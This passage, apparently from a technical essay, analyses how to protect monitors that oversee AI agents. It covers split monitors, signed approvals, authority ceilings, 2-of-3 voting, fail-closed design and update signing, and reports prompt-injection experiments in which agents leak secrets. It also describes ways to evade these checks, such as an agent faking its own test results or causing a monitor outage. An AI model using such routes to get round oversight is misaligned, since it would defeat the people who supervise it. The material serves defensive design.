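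The bundles also contain only what the collector observes. AEGIS records six kinds of system call, used to open, read and write files, make connections, send data and start programs. It doesn't record the calls that delete files, so if the agent deleted the build folder, the bundle might show that a deletion program had started, but not which files it removed.

No independent component observes the collector. Li, Niu and colleagues assume that the collector, the operating system's kernel and the scheduling system are trustworthy. An attacker who controlled the kernel could give the collector a false account of the agent's behaviour, and the collector would sign it every second. The verifier's challenges would not reveal this, because the collector would still answer them on time. The signature proves that somebody with the collector's key produced the bundle, but not that its contents are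 true.

Attesting the collector would at least show that it started with the right code. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for their own log, in which every tool call must go through an attested gateway. An outsider could then check the gateway's code instead of relying on the operator's promise not to turn recording off. They leave this to future work and note that a stolen attestation key or a route around the gateway would still defeat the scheme.

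### Detecting false state

Even with an accurate program and an intact log, an outsider needs separate evidence that the build folder is gone or that the report arrived. They can inspect the resource through a second channel or have the resource sign its answer. For approvals, a trusted path lets a person see and authorise the action without interference from other software. The table assumes that the monitor controls neither the second channel nor the keys involved.

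| Check | Forgery | Replay | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the result through a second channel | Detects a false result | Detects an old result if the second reading is current | Finds the result even if the monitor reports nothing |
| Have the resource sign its answer and a fresh challenge | Detects a false or altered answer | Detects an old answer | Reveals only that no answer arrived |
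| Have the user sign each approval over a trusted path | Detects a false approval | Detects reuse if the resource accepts each approval only once | Cannot distinguish a withheld approval from one the user never gave |

The developer could check that the upload happened by looking for the report on the company site from a phone with its own connection. To detect changes to the report, they could compare the file on the site with a copy the monitor couldn't alter. The phone should have read-only credentials so that the check doesn't create another way to change the site.

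Checking every result this way would take a lot of work, but occasional checks can be effective if the monitor can't predict them. Suppose the monitor gives $k$ false results, and the developer independently checks each result with probability $c$. The chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-c)^k.$$

Checking 5% of results would give about a 92% chance of catching at least one false result if there were 50, but only a 5% chance if there were just one. These checks also can't detect an extra action, such as a second transfer to an attacker, that leaves the checked result unchanged.

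Before the upload, the developer's phone could generate a nonce and send it to the company site through the monitor. After receiving the file, the site would sign a receipt containing the nonce, the file's hash and the time. The nonce would prevent the monitor from reusing an old receipt, and the hash would show whether the monitor had sent the right file.

The monitor can still discard the receipt. A missing receipt would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether the monitor, the network or the site was responsible. If no receipt arrives within a set time, the developer should treat the upload as unconfirmed and check it another way. The phone also needs to get the site's public key from a source the monitor doesn't control. Otherwise, the monitor could supply its own key and sign a false receipt.

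This method works poorly for the build folder. An ordinary disk doesn't have a signing key, and any statement about its contents comes from the software that reads it. If the monitor controls that software, a signature on the directory listing adds no assurance. The developer would have to read the disk from a system the monitor doesn't control.

A conventional trusted path protects the channel between the user and the monitor, so an agent can't display a fake approval window or press the approval button itself. But it doesn't protect the user from a subverted monitor, which can show one action and carry out another.

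A separate device can help with that. For the upload, the developer's phone could show the file and destination, then sign an approval containing them and a nonce from the company site. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend binding an approval to the approver's identity and the specific action, rather than recording only that somebody approved it. The site itself would have to check the signature before accepting the file, because a subverted monitor could skip the check.

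With this arrangement, the monitor couldn't replace the report with the customer list, because the file's hash would no longer match the approval. It also couldn't use the approval twice if the site recorded which nonces it had accepted. The monitor could still block an approved upload by withholding the approval, but it couldn't make a refused upload look approved.

The person still needs to understand what they are approving. If the phone displays only "report.pdf" and a long hash, the developer can't easily tell that the file contains a customer list. The phone would have to show the contents, and the developer would have to read them. Frequent requests would make careful reading less likely, so this method suits a few important actions better than every step an agent takes.

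Local actions need another solution, because a monitor that controls the disk can delete the build folder without anyone verifying a signed approval. An auditor who later compared the log with the developer's signed approvals might notice that the deletion had no approval, but only if the monitor had logged it.

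## Can the monitor's power be divided or limited?

Many outside checks reveal a subverted monitor only after it has acted. Designers can also limit the damage in advance by giving the monitor less power or requiring another party's approval before it acts.

Dividing power and limiting it are both ideas that predate AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for designing protection mechanisms, including least privilege and separation of privilege, which requires two keys for a protected action instead of one. Their reasoning, quoted in Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, is that different people, programs or organisations can hold the two keys, so one mistake, trick or betrayal is not enough to give an attacker access.

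Splitting a monitor into one component that decides and another that executes can satisfy least privilege without satisfying separation of privilege. Each component has fewer privileges than a monitor that does both, but if the executor obeys every decision, an attacker only has to take over the component that decides. Separation of privilege requires two parties that can each refuse an action.

### Splitting the monitor into four parts

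Suppose the developer's monitor is split into four programs on separate machines. The policy engine signs an approval for each permitted action. The enforcement point changes files and sends uploads, and should act only on a signed approval. The credential keeper stores the credential for the company site and, when it receives an approval, gives the enforcement point temporary access. The log service gets records directly from the other three.

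| Part the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the attacker still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Approve any deletion or upload, which the other parts then carry out | Keep those actions out of the log |
| Enforcement point | Change or delete any file it can reach, report false results, and send a different file from the approved one | Log in to the company site without an approval |
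| Credential keeper | Use the upload credential from another machine | Delete the build folder |
| Log service | Erase or invent records | Delete or upload anything |

The policy engine is still almost as dangerous as the undivided monitor. Fatmi's Faramesh has the same weakness.

Splitting the monitor also gives attackers more targets. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of subverting each of four parts, the chance of subverting at least one is $1-0.99^4$, or about 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single monitor. Smaller parts may be harder to subvert, so 1% each could be too high. Most of these attacks would do less damage than subverting the whole monitor, but subverting the policy engine would still be disastrous unless the other parts required a second approval that the policy engine can't produce.

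### AID-Guard and the stolen signing key

AID-Guard, the monitor that Tong and colleagues built for actions through outside services, applies this idea to one of its keys. For the upload, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer reviews the upload and signs an approval, which a gateway registers.
2. Trusted services check the agent's request against the approval. A database called the authority store ties the result to one session.
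3. The store reserves one use of the approval and records a capability, which here is a signed permission for that use.
4. The component that holds the upload credential finds the capability in the store, marks it as claimed and sends the exact request that the developer approved.

A capability forged with a stolen signing key fails at step 4, because the store has no matching record.

This makes one theft much less useful, but the store, the gateway, the key that signs the developer's approvals and the component that holds the credential remain single points of failure.

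The extra steps also slowed the agents and reduced the number of tasks they completed. In the unoptimised prototype, the median time for an action rose from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds. When each approval covered one exact request, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without protection, and Qwen3 Max completed 25, compared with 42. Tong and colleagues then tried approvals that allowed some variation in the request and could be used up to three times. In that comparison, completed tasks rose from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen, although random variation between runs may explain part of the increase. None of the 864 attack runs caused an unsafe action.

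### A ceiling on authority

Zhang and Zhang limit what an agent can gain over time. Their concern is an agent that changes while it works, for example by learning new skills or adding tools, and keeps permissions that the user gave to an earlier version. The user sets a ceiling $B$ at the start. If the system later proposes the permissions $P^{\mathrm{prop}}_t$, the monitor grants only

$$P_t = P^{\mathrm{prop}}_t \cap B,$$

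the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling.

Suppose the developer's ceiling allows deletions in the build directory and uploads to the company site, but the agent starts with permission only for the deletions. If the agent does well, the monitor may add the uploads. It cannot add the home directory, however well the agent does, because only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang require this because the agent often produces the evidence of its own success. An agent that runs its own tests could fake the results and obtain every permission under the ceiling, so the rule protects only what the ceiling excludes.

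The user also specifies which kinds of change to the agent or its task leave the permissions in force. After any other kind of change, such as a move from testing to deployment, the monitor suspends the permissions, even if every action would stay below the ceiling.

This design limits a hostile agent but not a hostile monitor, because the monitor computes the intersection itself. The ceiling would also limit the monitor if another party enforced it. For instance, the company site could issue a credential that lets the monitor add reports but not read or delete them.

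Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is difficult, since a high one gives weak protection and a low one interrupts useful work.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the internet company Cloudflare, applies the same approach to credentials. Each task gets its own credential, which expires by the time the task ends. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. Its permissions last ten minutes and cover the report, the two ledgers, a support service and a fixed form of message to the finance team.

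A short lifetime limits what an attacker can do with a copied credential, but a subverted monitor can keep requesting new ones unless a separate issuer can refuse. If the issuer grants credentials only for tasks that the developer has started, the monitor can't get new ones when no task is running.

Silverlock also ties each credential to a secret key, so someone who steals only the credential can't use it. DPoP, an existing standard for this, requires a fresh signature with every request. The signature covers the address and type of the request but not its content, so someone who intercepted the upload could replace the report with a customer list without invalidating the signature. Silverlock relies on the software that runs the agent's tools to send exactly what the policy approved. A subverted monitor running the tools could send something else, so the company site would need a separate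 signature over the file.

The design enforces the policy both in the network and in the software around the agent. If a bug lets a request past one check, the request should still have to pass the other. However, both checks get their policy from the same control plane, so an attacker who took it over could loosen both sets of rules at once.

### Checks made by the resource

The company site can refuse a request even if the monitor has approved it. When an approval depends on the current state of a resource, AID-Guard requires the outside service to confirm that the resource hasn't changed since the approval. If the developer approved replacing Monday's report and a colleague has since uploaded a newer one, the site would reject the replacement.

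The service can also detect duplicates. AID-Guard gives each request an identifier, and the service ties it to the request's exact content. If a request is repeated, the service returns the original result. If the same identifier arrives with different content, it returns an error. This helps when a reply gets lost and the monitor can't tell whether the upload happened. AID-Guard doesn't issue a new permission until the service confirms that the first request had no effect and can no longer have one. Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials with the test system of Stripe, a payments company, and every outcome matched their prediction.

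They also removed AID-Guard's own controls one at a time. Removing the single-use limit caused no duplicate actions, because the service's duplicate check caught the repeats. Removing the check that the request still matched the approval let a substituted request through, because the service couldn't check what the user had approved. A subverted monitor could also get around the duplicate check by giving the repeated request a new identifier. The site can prevent both problems only if it receives the developer's signed approval and accepts each approval once.

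### Two approvals out of three

The developer could also run three monitors and require two of them to approve each action. If an attacker subverts each one independently with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance of controlling at least two is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \approx 0.03\%.$$

Requiring more approvals makes an unauthorised action harder but lets outages block more work. The table assumes each monitor is also unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

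| Approvals needed | Chance that the attacker controls enough monitors | Share of time that outages block work |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring two approvals does well on both measures. It also prevents one subverted monitor from blocking legitimate work, which the stricter rule would allow.

Now suppose that, in addition, there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker finds a flaw shared by all three monitors. The chance of controlling at least two rises to

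$$0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0003 \approx 0.53\%,$$

almost 18 times the previous figure. Nearly all the remaining risk now comes from the shared flaw, so adding a fourth or fifth monitor with the same flaw would hardly help.

The effect on expected loss is similar. In the earlier example of ten agents with one account each, a single monitor left an expected loss of about 0.15 units. Three independent monitors with the two-approval rule would reduce it to about 0.05, assuming they stop the same 95% of ordinary attacks. If the monitors had the shared flaw, the expected loss would be about 0.10.

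Some component also has to count the approvals. If a single gateway does this, an attacker who controls the gateway can ignore all three monitors. For the upload, the company site can check the signatures itself. The build folder can't, but the developer could keep the files on a separate storage server that requires two signatures for a deletion. That server would then be another component to trust.

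### Do separately written monitors fail separately?

One way to avoid shared flaws is to have different teams write the three monitors. Researchers proposed this method, called N-version programming, in the 1970s to make software more reliable. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The method improves reliability only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

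Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, used 27 independently prepared versions of one program to test the assumption that such versions fail independently. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, notes that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected that assumption at the 99% confidence level for the problem they studied.

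In a follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Their analysis suggested that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce these shared failures. Having three teams use different tools may therefore give less protection than it appears to.

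The experiment covered one problem, and supporters of N-version programming disputed it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. The result means that designers shouldn't multiply small failure probabilities without evidence that the failures are independent. It doesn't prove that separate versions are useless, and the two-approval rule still helps when only one monitor has a flaw.

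Evidence that two monitors fail independently is hard to get. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is very high. Tests are even weaker evidence when there is an attacker, because automated tests find an input that fools both monitors only by chance, while an attacker can search for one and use it repeatedly.

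Language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same specification for this reason. But if one model writes all three monitors, it may well make the same mistake in each. Separately written programs can also share an operating system, an administrator or a bad policy. If the policy allows uploads to an attacker's site, all three monitors can work correctly and still approve an upload there.

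Approvers that work in different ways should share fewer flaws. For example, the company site could require one approval from a policy engine and another from the developer's phone. An attacker who took over the policy engine would still have to deceive the developer or compromise the phone.

### Holding effects before release

An example from *Kairos* shows why a monitor might hold an action instead of deciding at once. An attacker's setup guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would cause problems. Kairos puts the script in a temporary copy of the files that only the agent can see. The agent carries on, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks the transfer. The language-model adviser then reviews the sequence and discards the script.

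Outgoing requests can also wait, unless the agent needs the real reply to continue. In that case, the adviser has to decide before the request leaves.

The adviser can't override the written policy when it blocks an action. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the policy allowed 83% of actions in harmless tasks without consulting the adviser. A stricter version that blocked everything the policy couldn't settle had about the same rate of successful attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% under the full system.

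Holding actions reduces usefulness more in long tasks because later steps may depend on the held action. In a test of open-ended tasks under attack, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, while tasks with two or more kept 62%. The adviser can also make mistakes. When attackers rewrote their instructions to get past the system, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

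This arrangement protects against a hostile agent, which can't make a held action take effect by itself, but not against a hostile monitor. The monitor stores the held actions, chooses what the adviser sees and carries out the decision, so an attacker who controlled it could release an action without asking or show the adviser an edited history.

Holding actions before they take effect would limit the monitor too, if it couldn't release them alone. The company site could keep each new report unpublished until it received an approval signed on the developer's phone. A storage server that the monitor couldn't administer could keep deleted files for a week. The monitor could still delete the build folder from the working disk, but the developer would have time to notice and restore it.

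### A guard and a sandbox together

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested two security layers, a guard that examines a tool call before it runs and a sandbox that restricts file and network access while it runs. The sandbox had no network access, so a third component, the mediator, sent requests that the guard had approved.

In the main attack, a user asked the agent to upload a status report, and the agent also received a planted instruction to send a secret to the same approved service. Singh and Srinivasa measured harm by checking what arrived at the service and which protected files had changed, without relying on the guard's log. They ran a small set of tasks and then a larger one, each with a single model.

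| Setup | Harmful attack runs, small set | Harmless runs completed | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a filter for secrets | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

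The sandbox prevented all the observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. Adding the guard and mediator restored the uploads but let some secrets out, because the guard checked each upload's destination but not its content, and the mediator sent whatever the guard approved. An upload through the mediator therefore needed only the guard's approval, rather than approval from both layers.

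The filter looked for complete lines from files that contained secrets. It missed two leaks, both in the same task, because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line.

The layers worked better together for files. A follow-up paired SafeAgents, a commercial-style guard with a scanner and a language-model judge, with NVIDIA's OpenShell as the sandbox. An agent tried to change a protected file by using another name for it. SafeAgents alone allowed the change, but OpenShell's file restrictions prevented it. For uploads, the mediator again delivered the secret in both runs of one attack, this time in encoded form.

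Singh and Srinivasa then let the mediator send only one exact public message. This blocked two attacks, but it also blocked two legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line break differently. When they allowed harmless differences in format, the uploads succeeded and the attacks still failed. A strict content check can therefore work without blocking useful tasks, at least when somebody can specify the message in advance, but most reports are too unpredictable for that.

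Security layers can also interfere with each other. When Gore (2026) installed several products on coding agents in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a prompt-injection filter misclassified another security tool, a scanner for malicious add-ons, as an attack and stopped it from working. On Codex, the sandbox's network filter conflicted with Codex's own network software, so Gore had to do without the network filter. Counting the installed protections would not reveal these failures.

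### Fail-closed and fail-open monitors

When a monitor can't reach a decision, it can either fail closed, which blocks the action, or fail open, which lets it proceed. Failing open keeps agents working during an outage, but without supervision. If the monitor is unavailable 1% of the time, about 1% of ordinary actions go unchecked. A hostile agent could do much worse by causing an outage and acting before anyone repaired the monitor.

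Most of the designs in this section fail closed. Kairos treats an unreadable answer from its adviser as a refusal, and AID-Guard stops if it loses access to the authority store. In Silverlock's proposal, an agent gets the protected data it requests only after every enforcement point confirms that it has applied tighter restrictions.

In the SafeAgents tests, the language-model judge received 18 calls and failed to give a usable answer to 12 of them, which SafeAgents then blocked. When Singh and Srinivasa repeated the calls, the same 12 failed because the judge had used up its limit of 256 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, it recommended blocking all 18. If SafeAgents had failed open, it would have allowed 12 actions that the judge would probably have rejected.

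Failing closed can weaken security as well as disrupt work. During an outage, operators under pressure may turn the monitor off to get work moving again, which would make the system fail open. Requiring two people to authorise such an override would make it harder to do in haste.

The choice can also depend on the action. Deleting the build folder and uploading data should both fail closed, because delaying the deletion does little harm and an upload can't be undone. Reading a public help page is less risky, though even a web request can carry stolen data in its address.

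### Signed and staged updates

Whoever controls a monitor's updates can replace all its checks. A shared installer creates a similar risk. In Gore's system, SHarD, one command downloads a script from a public code repository and runs it to set up the sandbox, the add-on scanner and the restrictions on tools. Gore found that these controls worked as well as they did when installed separately. But an attacker who could change the script could weaken all of them on every new installation.

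Zhang and Zhang say that changes to enforcement should fail closed and require an update path outside the agent's authority. This prevents an agent from loosening its own restrictions, but it doesn't protect against a compromised publisher.

A digital signature lets the monitor reject an update that somebody altered after the publisher signed it. A signature would do little against an attack like the one on LiteLLM if the compromised build system could also sign releases. The principle of separation of privilege suggests requiring a second signature from a reviewer who checks the release on another machine and keeps their signing key there. The monitor should also refuse to return to an older version without special authorisation, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a signed release with a known flaw.

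Staged updates go to a few machines first, which limits the damage from an accidental fault such as CrowdStrike's. They are less reliable against an attacker, who can write malicious code that does nothing until the update has reached every machine. Delaying installation still gives other people time to find the problem. A one-day delay would have kept a monitor from installing the malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would also delay urgent security fixes.

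If an action needs approval from two of three monitors, the developer can update one monitor at a time. A malicious update to the first monitor would give the attacker only one approval. Installing the same update on a second monitor would give the attacker the second approval, so the developer should examine the first monitor's decisions before updating another.

Staging a policy change means that the monitors temporarily follow different policies. Under the two-approval rule, a newly forbidden upload could still go ahead until the second monitor received the new policy, so urgent restrictions need a faster route than new permissions. New permissions can usually wait, and Silverlock would apply them only to future tasks, so that no update could give more power to an agent already running.
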